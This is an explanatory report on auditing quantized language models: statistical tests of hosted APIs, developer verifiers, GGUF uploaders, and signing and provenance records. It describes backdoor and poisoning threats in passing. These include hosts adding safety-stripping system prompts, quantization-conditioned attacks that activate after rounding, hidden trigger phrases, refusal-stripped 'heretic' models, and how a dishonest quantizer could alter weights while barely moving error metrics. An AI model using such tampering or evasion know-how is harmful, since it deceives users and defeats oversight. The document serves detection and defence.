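
Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had quantized themselves. They used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and collected ten continuations of each from both the original and the quantized version. The table gives the share of trials in which the test detected the quantized version.

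| Model | 4-bit (NF4) | 8-bit (INT8) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63% | 24% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so detection rates of 6% or 8% are hardly better than chance. It detects most 4-bit copies, but whether it detects an 8-bit copy depends heavily on the model.

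"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" audited 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models. Eleven of the 31 differed from Meta's weights, even though the test accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

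A failed test doesn't mean that the host quantized the model. Perplexity's replies varied less than the reference replies, which a lower temperature could also cause. A passed test doesn't rule out quantization either. Together AI passed on every model and task, although it was the only one of the nine companies that had disclosed quantizing its models. (Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

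The auditor also has to guess the host's chat template. The default Llama-3.1 template inserts the current date, but the hosts' token counts suggested that they were not using that template, so Gao and colleagues switched their local copy to the older Llama-3 template. Otherwise, they might have flagged a host for leaving out the date.

### A test that needs one reply per prompt

Sending the same prompt ten times is unusual, so a dishonest host could look for it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by asking the host for only one reply to each of 100 ordinary user prompts. The auditor runs the reference model locally to generate 100 replies to each prompt, then scores every reply, including the host's, by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens. Each host reply gets a percentile among the 100 local replies to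 the same prompt.

If the host is running the same model, its percentiles should be spread evenly, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. The Cramér–von Mises test is a standard way to check this. If far more than ten of the 100 replies land in the bottom tenth, for example, the model or its settings have changed.

Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power across every rate of substitution, from a host that never uses the quantized copy to one that always does. With 4-bit copies, the new test's average power was 64% for Llama-3.2-3B, 59% for Mistral 7B and 39% for Gemma-2 9B, compared with 63%, 50% and 21% for MMD with the same number of API calls. With 8-bit copies, the new test's average power was only 13%, 5% and 5%, so it did no better than chance for Mistral and Gemma.

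The test was much better at catching a host that secretly adds a system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety training. Average power was between 86% and 90% for the six combinations of model and prompt tested. Such a prompt is a more serious safety problem than most quantization, and it also changes the model's output more.

The two tests mostly agreed on live services, but MMD flagged Hugging Face's service for Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. The service had removed the space at the start of each reply. This shifted every later character by one position, and MMD compares replies position by position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged the service in 21% of trials.

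### Mixed traffic and harmless differences

A host can hide a cheaper copy by using it for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* by mixing replies from 8-bit and full-precision versions of 70-billion-weight Llama models. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test can easily tell these versions apart when a host uses only one of them. When 20% of replies came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest host. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark prompts and send only those to the real model.

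A test strict enough to catch an 8-bit copy may also flag an honest host that has only changed its runtime. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with greedy decoding and ran the same prompts on local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones. The researchers think the likely causes are small variations in GPU arithmetic and differences between the hosts' algorithms.

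Researchers who surveyed 11 providers in March 2025 see more promise in methods that use more than the model's text output. The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens reveal much more about its weights, but 4 of the 11 providers didn't return any. Hosts could also run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that can prove to the user which software and weights it has loaded. On one NVIDIA GPU serving 64 requests at once, this reduced throughput by less than 3%. However, the host has to offer it, and the user has to trust the hardware maker.

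*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes another approach, in which the auditor uses proofs to verify the host's computation instead of the text it returns. Gao and colleagues had ruled out cryptographic proofs in 2024 because they were too slow. One earlier system took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

### Deciding which differences count

Later text-only tests have made some progress against mixed traffic. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each reply separately, so that a few replies from another model stand out. If s_t is how surprising token t is to the claimed model (the negative logarithm of its probability), the score is

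$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where H_t and σ_t² are the average and variance of the surprise that the claimed model would expect at that point. If the claimed model wrote the reply, z should usually be close to zero. The auditor chooses the temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero overall, then counts replies with a score above 3.

To set a limit on such replies, they ran the claimed model in 16 to 19 configurations that they considered legitimate, varying the temperature, repetition penalties, system prompt and weight precision. The limit was between 5 and 8 replies in 200, depending on the model and reply length. An audit requires a local copy of the weights, 200 requests, less than $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes on a GPU.

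The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints. When a host answered 10% of requests with a different model, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. After Mei and colleagues recalibrated MMD and the rank-based test to accept the same legitimate configurations, neither had any power against 10% substitution.

This method is nearly useless for finding a quantized copy, though, because it counts 8-bit and 4-bit weights as legitimate configurations. With short replies, it flagged endpoints that serve 4-bit floating-point weights in at most 1.3% of audits. With long replies, it never flagged the three Qwen endpoints and flagged the five Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits. Four of the Gemma endpoints also ignored the requested temperature, so quantization may not be the reason they were flagged.

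Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, made the opposite choice and counted quantization as a deviation. Their method had an average power of 85% to detect a host that diverted 30% of requests, and it could estimate the share diverted. Among hosts offering the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs for differences in quantization or low-level GPU code. If nearly every pair of hosts differs detectably, a user learns little from hearing that a particular host differs.

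Two other methods use harmless questions that a host would struggle to recognise as an audit. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it tends to repeat the same wrong answers. In simulations, this detected 95% of hosts that substituted another model for 15% of requests. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses requests such as "pick a random number from 1 to 100", since each model gives some answers more often than others. About 120 one-word answers are enough to check a model's identity with an error rate of 10.6%. In 10 of 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model, the answers differed as much as those of two different models would.

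### Moonshot's tests of its own hosts

A model's developer has better reference data than an outside auditor and can design tests around the errors hosts make. Moonshot AI began doing this for Kimi K2 in 2025 because hosts differed so much in how well the model called tools. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and checks whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service does, and whether the calls have the right format. The same test exposed vLLM's missing template marker.

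Moonshot measures agreement with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). P is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the host also made. Because sampling is random, Moonshot's service averaged only 76% against itself when rerun on K2 Thinking, so Moonshot accepts any score above 73%. The threshold for an earlier version, K2-0905, is 80%. The table gives some of the results from November 2025.

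| Model | Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking | Fireworks | 73% or more | 100% |
| K2 Thinking | Together | 73% or more | 84.6% |
| K2 Thinking | NovitaAI | 72.2% | 96.5% |
| K2 Thinking | Chutes | 68.1% | 83.1% |
| K2-0905 | Together | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| K2-0905 | Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| K2-0905 | Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Two of the 11 outside hosts fell below the limit for K2 Thinking, and two of 12 did for K2-0905. Among the hosts that failed, Chutes called tools on 3,657 requests, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot's service, while Nebius called them about half as often as Moonshot did. The cause isn't clear from these results. Moonshot's advice to hosts covers outdated software and known tool-call problems in vLLM, but not the weights.

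In April 2026, Moonshot replaced this test with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a broader set of six checks released alongside Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had been reporting odd benchmark scores since K2 Thinking came out. Many of these came from the wrong sampler settings, so Moonshot fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 in its own service's thinking mode. It then found large differences between its service and other hosts on another benchmark, and further tests showed that such differences were widespread.

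| Check | What the host has to do | Faults it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Accept the required settings and reject others | Wrong sampler settings |
| OCRBench | Read text in images | A broken image pipeline (takes five minutes) |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME2025 | Solve competition mathematics with very long answers | KV cache bugs and damage from quantization |
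| Tool calls | Match Moonshot's decisions and use the right format | Template and tool-reading errors |
| SWE-Bench | Fix software bugs as an agent | Failures over a long series of steps |

Pre-verification is the simplest check. It sends requests with correct and incorrect values of five settings, including temperature and top-p, according to *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* in the documentation for EvalScope, a testing toolkit that includes the check. A host that silently accepts an incorrect value fails. The mathematics check is the most relevant to quantization because its answers are long enough for small errors to build up, unlike those in a short benchmark. K2.6 is already a 4-bit model, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card notes, so the mathematics check tests for damage beyond the developer's own rounding.

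The set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot has published all the checks except SWE-Bench, which depends on its internal test environment. It also promised a public leaderboard of hosts, but the announcement gives scores only for its own service, such as 98.4% on AIME2025. The tool-call results from 2025 are therefore better evidence about third-party hosts.

Moonshot AI also sells access to these models, so it has a commercial interest in other hosts looking worse. In the newsletter that announced its K2 Thinking results, it promoted its official API as better at calling tools. This conflict of interest is less worrying because Moonshot published the test code and half of the tool-call requests, so a host can rerun much of the test and dispute its score.

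### A faithful copy of an unsafe model

None of the six checks includes a harmful request. A hosted copy could pass them all and still refuse such requests less often than Moonshot's service does, just as some of Kadadekar's builds kept their quality scores but refused less often. A strict equality test might also fail builds like Kaya's 8-bit ones, whose safety barely changed.

Even a perfect match only means the host's copy is as safe as the original. GLM-5.2 never refused during CAISI's ten exploit-development tasks, and a host that reproduced CAISI's setup exactly would presumably help with those tasks too. If a hostile trainer had hidden a phrase in the weights, a host with a matching copy would serve that as well.

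A user who cares about refusals can adapt Gao and colleagues' method by using harmful prompts and setting k to 1 when both replies are refusals and 0 otherwise. If the reference model refuses a prompt with probability p and the host's copy refuses it with probability q, the MMD for that prompt is

$$p^2 + q^2 - 2pq = (p - q)^2$$

Averaging this over the prompts detects changes even when lost refusals on some prompts cancel out new refusals on others, but it doesn't show whether the refusal rate rose or fell. The paired test used for downloaded builds shows the direction, and it also works through an API because it needs only the replies.

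Both tests require reference replies, and few users can run a model as large as Kimi K2.6, so most would have to get the replies from the developer's service or from the results it publishes for each prompt. A host that follows Moonshot's rules rejects a temperature of 0, which rules out greedy decoding, so users would need a larger test. They would also have to repeat the test regularly, because the host can change its build or runtime at any time without notice.

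## Who makes the quantized file: developers, registries and anonymous uploaders

Someone who downloads a model, unlike someone who uses a hosted one, can choose who made the file. The usual advice is to get it from a trusted party. *EvoCache* (2026) audited the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of the 100 most-downloaded language models, 61 had builds from at least two independent publishers. The audit also found 738 cases in which different publishers had applied the same quantization type to the same model. In 724 of them (98.1%), the publishers shared no identical file. Some of these files may differ only in their metadata, but someone who tests one publisher's Q4_K_M file has usually not tested the file another publisher offers for the same model.

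### Builds from the developer

In June 2026, Google released versions of its Gemma 4 models that it had trained to withstand rounding to Q4_0, a simple 4-bit GGUF type. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* offers finished GGUF files for llama.cpp, compressed files for vLLM, and unquantized checkpoints for others to convert. Qwen has also published GGUF files for some of its models. For these finished files, the company that trained the model also did the rounding.

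An official build hasn't necessarily been tested, though. Google claims in its announcement that the quality is better than with ordinary quantization, but it includes no refusal results. The model card for Google's *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, an earlier official 4-bit chat model, gives benchmark scores only for the pre-trained models, before Google turned them into chat models. Its safety summary reports few policy violations across all model sizes, using English prompts only, and doesn't mention the 4-bit file. The Decoder pointed out that Google had released no updated benchmarks to support its claim that the Gemma 3 models were robust to quantization. Google may well have tested the 4-bit files internally, but users have no results to check.

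Developers also make mistakes when they package a build. Google gave that same Gemma 3 file the wrong metadata for control tokens, the markers that separate turns in a conversation, and this slightly worsened the model's chat replies. Google also left one large table of weights at 16 bits, which made the file 17.2 GB instead of 15.6 GB. An uploader called stduhpf published a repaired version, *google-gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf-small*, after other volunteers had found the metadata error and worked out the fix. The repaired file scored 82.9% on a commonsense test, the same as Google's.

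Google's unquantized checkpoints can be hard to convert accurately because training has already placed their weights on a 4-bit grid. A converter that chooses a different grid rounds the weights a second time, as in the Kimi K3 conversion. This can happen even when both grids are Q4_0, because llama.cpp may choose a different step for a block. Unsloth, which makes software for training and running models, reports the effect on the 26-billion-weight model in *Gemma 4 QAT*. After llama.cpp's standard Q4_0 conversion, the model's most likely next token matched the reference only 70.2% of the time. Unsloth raised this to 85.6%, with a slightly smaller file, by adjusting the conversion to fit Google's grid more closely.

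Unsloth ran this comparison itself and has an interest in its builds looking better. It also doesn't say whether the standard conversion was Google's GGUF file. According to *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT QAT Q4_0* (2026), a repackaged copy of that file, Google's version is 14.44 GB, exactly the size Unsloth gives for the standard conversion. That suggests the two files have the same layout, but not that they have the same weights.

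### Registries and curated collections

Many people never see an uploader's name, because they install models through an application such as Ollama or LM Studio. Google named both as partners when it released the Gemma 4 builds. Ollama's library gives each model a short name, such as gemma4:12b, which doesn't show who converted the file or which quantization type it uses. The repackaged Gemma file's page lists gemma4:12b as a Q4_K_M build. Google trained its special versions for Q4_0, so someone who types the short name apparently gets an ordinary build rather than one of those versions.

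Curation doesn't guarantee testing. Patodiya found seven builds from Ollama's official library practically useless. Faults can also arise between the hub and the application. A user reported in the forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* that a Gemma 4 file ran in Ollama with a simplified template, although the file seemed to contain the full one. A reply blamed the connection between Hugging Face and Ollama, not the person who had quantized the model.

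LM Studio's collection on Hugging Face, lmstudio-community, is one of the site's largest sources of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that it accounted for 4.0% of downloads over the site's whole history and 16.4% in a more recent period. LM Studio also sponsors bartowski, a prolific individual uploader, so curated collections and individual uploaders aren't always independent of each other. LM Studio lets users publish modified listings of existing models on its own hub. One such listing, for Gemma 4 12B, has the label "Forked from google/gemma-4-12b-qat" and a field for the underlying files. Someone who notices only the word "google" might mistake it for Google's own listing.

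### Individual and group uploaders

Some volunteers disclose more about their method than the developers do. *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of MiniMax-M2.7 by MiniMaxAI*, bartowski's page for a large model from the Chinese company MiniMax, names the llama.cpp release used and links to the sample text for the importance matrix. With these, someone else could attempt the same conversion. The page describes each of its 26 builds in a few words, such as "Very high quality, near perfect", but gives no test scores.

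Unsloth publishes more measurements. It chooses a separate precision for each type of layer, and describes its sample text as long chats and examples of tool use. For the Qwen3.5 models, Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* covers more than 150 comparisons and 121 experimental configurations, and Unsloth released the files so that others could check them. It also promised to publish two metrics for every future build. One is perplexity and the other is KL divergence, which measures how far a build's next-token probabilities are from the original's. If the original gives token *i* probability p_i and the build gives it q_i, the divergence is

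$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the original model and the build give identical probabilities. If the original starts a refusal with probability 88% and starts to comply with probability 12%, while the build's probabilities are 80% and 20%, the divergence at that token is 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.80) + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.20) ≈ 0.023. The table shows Unsloth's results for three publishers' Q4_K_M builds of one Qwen3.5 model.

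| Publisher | File size (GB) | Perplexity | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesSedai | 20.62 | 6.567 | 0.0096 |
| bartowski | 19.77 | 6.610 | 0.0182 |
| Unsloth | 18.49 | 6.605 | 0.0192 |

The three files have the same type name, but the largest is 12% bigger than the smallest and has half the divergence. None of these numbers measures safety. Divergence is an average over every token in ordinary text, but a refusal can depend on one token.

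Perplexity and KL divergence can mislead even about capability. Unsloth cites an outside test in which its own 2-bit build of MiniMax-M2.5 beat AesSedai's 3-bit build on programming and general knowledge, although AesSedai's had scored better on both metrics.

Hodgkinson describes the group mradermacher as well known for converting models in bulk. The group also takes requests from the public. Users in one request thread, *coder3101 heretic variants of QAT Gemma4*, discussed the poor accuracy of standard Gemma 4 conversions and hoped that Unsloth would suggest improvements to llama.cpp's developers.

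Smaller uploaders vary widely in what they check before publishing. Youssofal, in *MiniMax M2.7 GGUF*, reports briefly testing every build for coherent text, reasoning and code. The uploader of a 4-bit Gemma 4 model listed by FriendliAI says that no benchmarks have been run on it and that readers should treat published scores as describing the 16-bit model. This disclosure is more useful than saying nothing, because users learn which results are missing.

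### One fault in several uploaders' files

In April 2026, people measuring the perplexity of MiniMax-M2.7 builds started getting "NaN" ("not a number") instead of a score. Programs return NaN when a calculation has no valid result, for example because a value has grown too large to store. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M2.7-GGUF* describes tests on builds from three publishers.

| Publisher | Builds tested | Builds that failed | Response |
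|---|---|---|---|
| bartowski | 26 | 10 | Warning and workaround on the model page |
| Unsloth | 23 | 5 | Replacement files |
| AesSedai | 4 | 1 | Deleted the file |

In total, 16 of the 53 builds failed. Unsloth traced most of the failures to one group of weights in block 61 of the model, which those builds stored as 4-bit or 5-bit k-quants. Some smaller builds, including 2-bit ones, worked normally. The perplexity test splits a long text into chunks, and 15 of the 16 builds failed only at chunk 32, so a few short questions might not have exposed the fault.

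The publishers disagreed about the repair. QuantPasture (2026), in *MiniMax M2.7 GGUF*, withdrew a faulty Q4_K_M file on 12 April and three days later used Unsloth's finding to upload a working version with those weights at 6 bits. bartowski thought the fault was most likely in llama.cpp, and told people with NVIDIA graphics cards to compile the program with a particular option. bartowski's warning lists eight of the ten builds that Unsloth found faulty, but the download table on the same page still marks two of those eight as "recommended". Unsloth also suspected that numbers were overflowing in llama.cpp, but said it didn't know the exact cause.

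Switching from one reputable uploader to another wouldn't reliably have avoided this fault, because they all relied on llama.cpp. Having several uploaders did help people find and fix it within days. But replacing a file on the hub doesn't change the copies that people have already downloaded or republished. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that others had repackaged each original model in its collection an average of 2.4 times, and that these copies stayed up after the original repository was removed, so correcting an original presumably wouldn't fix its copies either.

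### The case for independent uploaders

Independent uploaders make files for hardware that developers don't cover. Google's Gemma 4 release targets Q4_0 and a mobile format, while bartowski's MiniMax-M2.7 builds range from 47 to 243 GB, so people with very different amounts of memory can find one that fits. Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models* directs readers to community builds as alternatives.

Uploaders also publish quickly, which leaves less time for testing. *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, from The Kaitchup, a newsletter that independently tests quantized models, describes a race to publish the first GGUF files of each new model. The first files attract heavy downloads and application makers promote them, so uploaders have little reason to wait for careful tests. In the newsletter's own tests, each build took 10 to 20 hours to answer 750 benchmark questions on rented GPUs at $2.59 an hour,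 or at least $26 per build. That is affordable for one build but expensive for an uploader who publishes 26 builds of every new model.

Having several uploaders is probably most useful because they check other people's work. Volunteers found the metadata error in Google's Gemma 3 file, and Unsloth tested its competitors' MiniMax builds along with its own. If only the developer published builds, there would be fewer such comparisons. However, these checks have focused on broken output and benchmark scores, so they could easily miss a build that writes well but refuses less often.

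### How people choose a file

There is little direct evidence on how people choose between two builds of the same model. Fogel and colleagues say that users treat high download counts as an informal sign of safety. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), a literature review, includes a similar claim about models in general, that popularity affects people's choice more than maintenance and quality do.

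Popularity can be a poor guide to quality. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared models that classify the sentiment of a text and found that one ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by accuracy on one of the test sets. The paper advises against relying on downloads or likes alone. Download counts for builds can also favor an individual volunteer over the model's developer. Google's official Gemma 3 file showed 429 downloads in a month, while a version repaired by a volunteer, stduhpf, showed 5,319. The counts may cover different months, and users have to accept Google's conditions before they can download the official file. The repaired version was a reasonable choice in this case, but not because it had more downloads.

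Hugging Face also displays a "model tree" that links a build to the model it came from, based on what the uploader claims. On bartowski's page, for instance, two fields identify MiniMax's model as the base and the files as quantized versions of it. A file's real origin can be more complicated. The repaired Gemma 3 file combines Google's weights with a table taken from one of bartowski's builds, and readers learn this only from stduhpf's description. Uploaders also contradict each other. bartowski lists the license for MiniMax-M2.7 as modified MIT, while Youssofal says that this is wrong and that commercial use needs permission.

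Whether a model is labeled "quantized" depends on its uploader. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found no single official field identifying the quantized models on the site, so it searched names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

A hostile uploader can imitate all of these signals. In a November talk at an OWASP (2026) software-security conference, Fogel and Omer Hofman argued that Hugging Face itself makes a tampered file look credible. A copied model card, the site's metadata viewer and clean scan results all reassure users. A detailed model card is weak evidence of who made a file, since copying one takes seconds.

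Trusting an account name also means trusting whoever controls the account now. An attacker who took over a popular account could replace a file without changing its name, and people who downloaded by name would get the new version. The replacement might not look suspicious, because honest uploaders often change their files too. The history of one Unsloth repository shows danielhanchen renaming and removing several files, then adding Google's updated chat template in July 2026. Someone who wants to get the same file again has to record its hash or the exact revision of the repository.

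### What a trusted source can guarantee

Choosing a trusted uploader helps most against a hostile redistributor. Downloading from the developer's real account avoids an unknown middleman who might have altered the template or retrained the weights. A well-known independent uploader offers less protection, because the user has to trust one more party, but far more than an account created last week.

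Choosing a trusted source does less to prevent accidental changes. A developer that tested only the 16-bit model can release an official quantized build that refuses less often. The best case is a release such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested at the precision it published. An uploader's good results on one model also don't guarantee good results on the next. The Kaitchup found that Unsloth's 2-bit builds of the largest Qwen3.5 model scored almost the same as the original. Broadly the same quantization method gave poor results on MiniMax M2.5, and even 4-bit builds of that model from several publishers could fall far short of the original.

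A file with no defects can also fail on the user's machine. In the MiniMax post, Unsloth warned that version 13.2 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its graphics cards, made some low-bit builds produce gibberish, whatever the model. More than 50 people had confirmed that switching to an older version fixed the problem.

The quantizer's reputation doesn't protect users from a hostile trainer, because an honest, accurate conversion is enough to trigger a quantization-conditioned attack. If the trainer also publishes the quantized file, the label "official" shows only that the file came from the attacker. The danger is greatest when a respected uploader converts models from little-known accounts on request. The models in the mradermacher thread were "heretic" versions of Gemma, which other people had modified to stop them refusing. Anyone who downloaded an accurate conversion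 would get a model with its refusals removed, even though Google had trained the original and a well-known group had made the file.

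## Signatures, build records and rebuilding a quantized file

Users would depend less on an uploader's reputation if they could check a file's origin themselves. A digital signature can already show who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It is harder to show that a Q4_K_M build came from a particular checkpoint, because whoever quantized it has to record how they did it, and someone else has to be able to repeat the conversion.

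### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice for model files, produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight in a 4.9 GB file gives a completely different hash, and the function is designed to prevent anyone from making a second file with the same hash.

A hash on a download page can reveal a damaged download, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the page, because the attacker can replace both the file and the hash. A publisher can also sign the file, using a private key to compute a digital signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and an attacker who replaces the file can't produce a valid one without the private key. Users still need a way to know that the public key belongs to the publisher.

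### OpenSSF Model Signing, step by step

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing models, from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works with any type of model file, including GGUF. Publishers can use their own long-lived keys, but the developers recommend Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how this works:

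1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in to an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and is valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The program signs the manifest, so that one signature covers all the files.
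4. The signature and certificate go into a public transparency log. A company can watch the log for models that an insider has signed in its name without permission.
5. The publisher uploads the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model files unchanged.
6. The user's program checks the signature, the identity and the log entry. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

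Because the key is temporary, the publisher has no long-lived secret for an attacker to steal. The log entry lets users verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

In the last step, the user has to specify whose signature to expect, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account, and the signature will be valid for that account. In IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models, for example, the expected identity is Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

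### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge, and users can verify them with a free tool. An example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* guide checks a copy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct against NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that the user has the copy NVIDIA published, but not that Meta made that copy.

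Google has tried a more automatic approach on Kaggle, its model hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity. This is convenient, but the signature can't reveal changes made before the upload. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter a model between training and publication.

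Most GGUF users get their files from Hugging Face. According to its *Signing commits with GPG*, uploaders can choose to sign their commits, the recorded changes to a repository. The signature proves who made the change. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that, of the hubs examined, only Hugging Face had active, documented security measures, such as its malware scans. But neither the scans nor a signed commit shows which checkpoint a build came from.

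Ollama identifies a model by a digest that includes a SHA-256 hash, as samhita-alla noted in *remove sha256 as it's already available in the digest* (2025). The digest lets the program detect a corrupted download, but it is not a signature. If someone replaced a model in the registry, the new file would have a new digest.

Even where signatures exist, people may not check them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcing signatures on downloaded models was still manual. Sigstore's developers have built a tool that automatically checks models on company server clusters (Sigstore, *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*), but it doesn't help someone who runs a GGUF file on a laptop.

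### The missing link between the original and the copy

If Meta signed the 16-bit weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the signature would not verify a Q4_K_M build. The build is a different file with a different hash, and nobody can work out one hash from the other. CoSAI therefore recommends that whoever quantizes a model sign the result as a new artifact.

A signature on the quantized file identifies the quantizer, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a sabotaged file. Separate signatures on the original and the quantized copy don't show that the copy was made from the original.

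An attestation could connect a quantized file to the checkpoint it came from. This signed statement would record the hashes of both, along with the name, version and settings of the tool that did the conversion. OpenSSF's format doesn't yet do this. Its signed statement lists file paths and hashes, with room for more information, according to the page for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software that implements the format. In its September 2025 paper, CoSAI listed signed provenance as an aim for future releases.

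GGUF files record some of their history, but this information is unsigned and incomplete. Liu and Tsai found that 62 of 198 popular files recorded details of the importance matrix. No standard field records the llama.cpp release or the computer used for the conversion. One field gives the version of the quantization format, which is easy to mistake for the version of the quantization tool. Whoever makes the file can also change this information. The Debian Linux manual page for llama.cpp's quantization tool lists an option to override any metadata field, and another option hides the importance matrix. Hugging Face's "model tree" has the same weakness because it repeats what the uploader entered.

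### Sharif's proposed quantization record

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a signed record for this step, as part of a chain that runs from training data to individual replies. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sharif submitted it as an individual, and it has no formal standing. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, was due to expire on 2 October. Liu and Tsai cite a second version from 26 August, which would expire in late February 2027 under the usual six-month limit.

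The table compares the quantization record in the March version with the metadata in a typical GGUF file.

| Information | GGUF and hub metadata | Sharif's record |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | Optional name or link | Name, hash and signature |
| Quantization type | Yes | Yes |
| Tool | No standard field for the release | Release and hash of the program |
| Importance matrix | Sometimes its file name and similar details | No field |
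| Compiler and processor | No | No field |
| Rounding error in each layer | No | Maximum and mean squared error |
| Hash of the finished file | Not in the metadata | Yes |
| Signature | No | Yes |

Sharif's record is better because a quantizer who signs a false statement leaves evidence of it, but a verifier couldn't use it to repeat most conversions. The hash of the quantization program doesn't help much, since it identifies the program without describing how to build it. Two honest people can also get different hashes when they compile the same release. bmwiedemann (2025), a developer who works on the openSUSE operating system, reported in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* that compiling llama.cpp on different machines produced different programs. The project accepted a change that lets people avoid this.

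### Can rounding error expose sabotage?

Sharif suggests that unusually large rounding errors in particular layers may reveal tampering during quantization. Each tool would have a maximum acceptable error for each method, and users would reject files that exceed it. The draft proposes no limits. Its one example gives a layer a maximum error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003, which is impossible because the mean squared error can't exceed the square of the maximum error, about 0.0000014. The numbers are presumably placeholders.

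The check would be useless against a quantization-conditioned attack, the first quantization threat that Sharif lists. The person quantizing the model is honest in such an attack, so every entry in the record would be true. The errors wouldn't look unusual either. In Egashira and colleagues' basic method, the retraining that makes the published checkpoint behave well can only move each weight between its current value and its rounded value. A weight of 0.053 that rounds to 0.06 may move to 0.057, for example, which reduces its error from 0.007 to 0.003. Some weights may end up rounding differently, but the method doesn't require larger errors, and they will often be smaller.

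Sharif also describes this attack as having an "88.7% success rate". In the paper by Egashira and colleagues, 88.7% is the difference in code security between the full-precision and quantized models. It matches a result in which the share of secure completions fell from 100.0% to 11.3% after quantization. The attack is severe, but the figure doesn't mean that 88.7% of attempts to poison a model succeed.

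Measuring error makes more sense against a dishonest quantizer, who really does alter the weights. It would probably catch crude changes, such as swapping in a layer from another model. Small changes are a different matter. With a rounding step of Δ, ordinary rounding gives a mean squared error of about Δ²/12. If the quantizer moves a share *f* of the weights by one extra step in a random direction, this adds about *f*Δ², so the error rises by a factor of

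$$\frac{\Delta^2/12 + f\Delta^2}{\Delta^2/12} = 1 + 12f$$

Changing 0.2% of the weights would raise the mean squared error by only 2.4%. A careful attacker could raise it even less by choosing weights that lie almost halfway between two grid values. With a step of 0.02, a weight of 0.0502 should round to 0.06, with an error of 0.0098, but rounding it to 0.04 gives an error of 0.0102.

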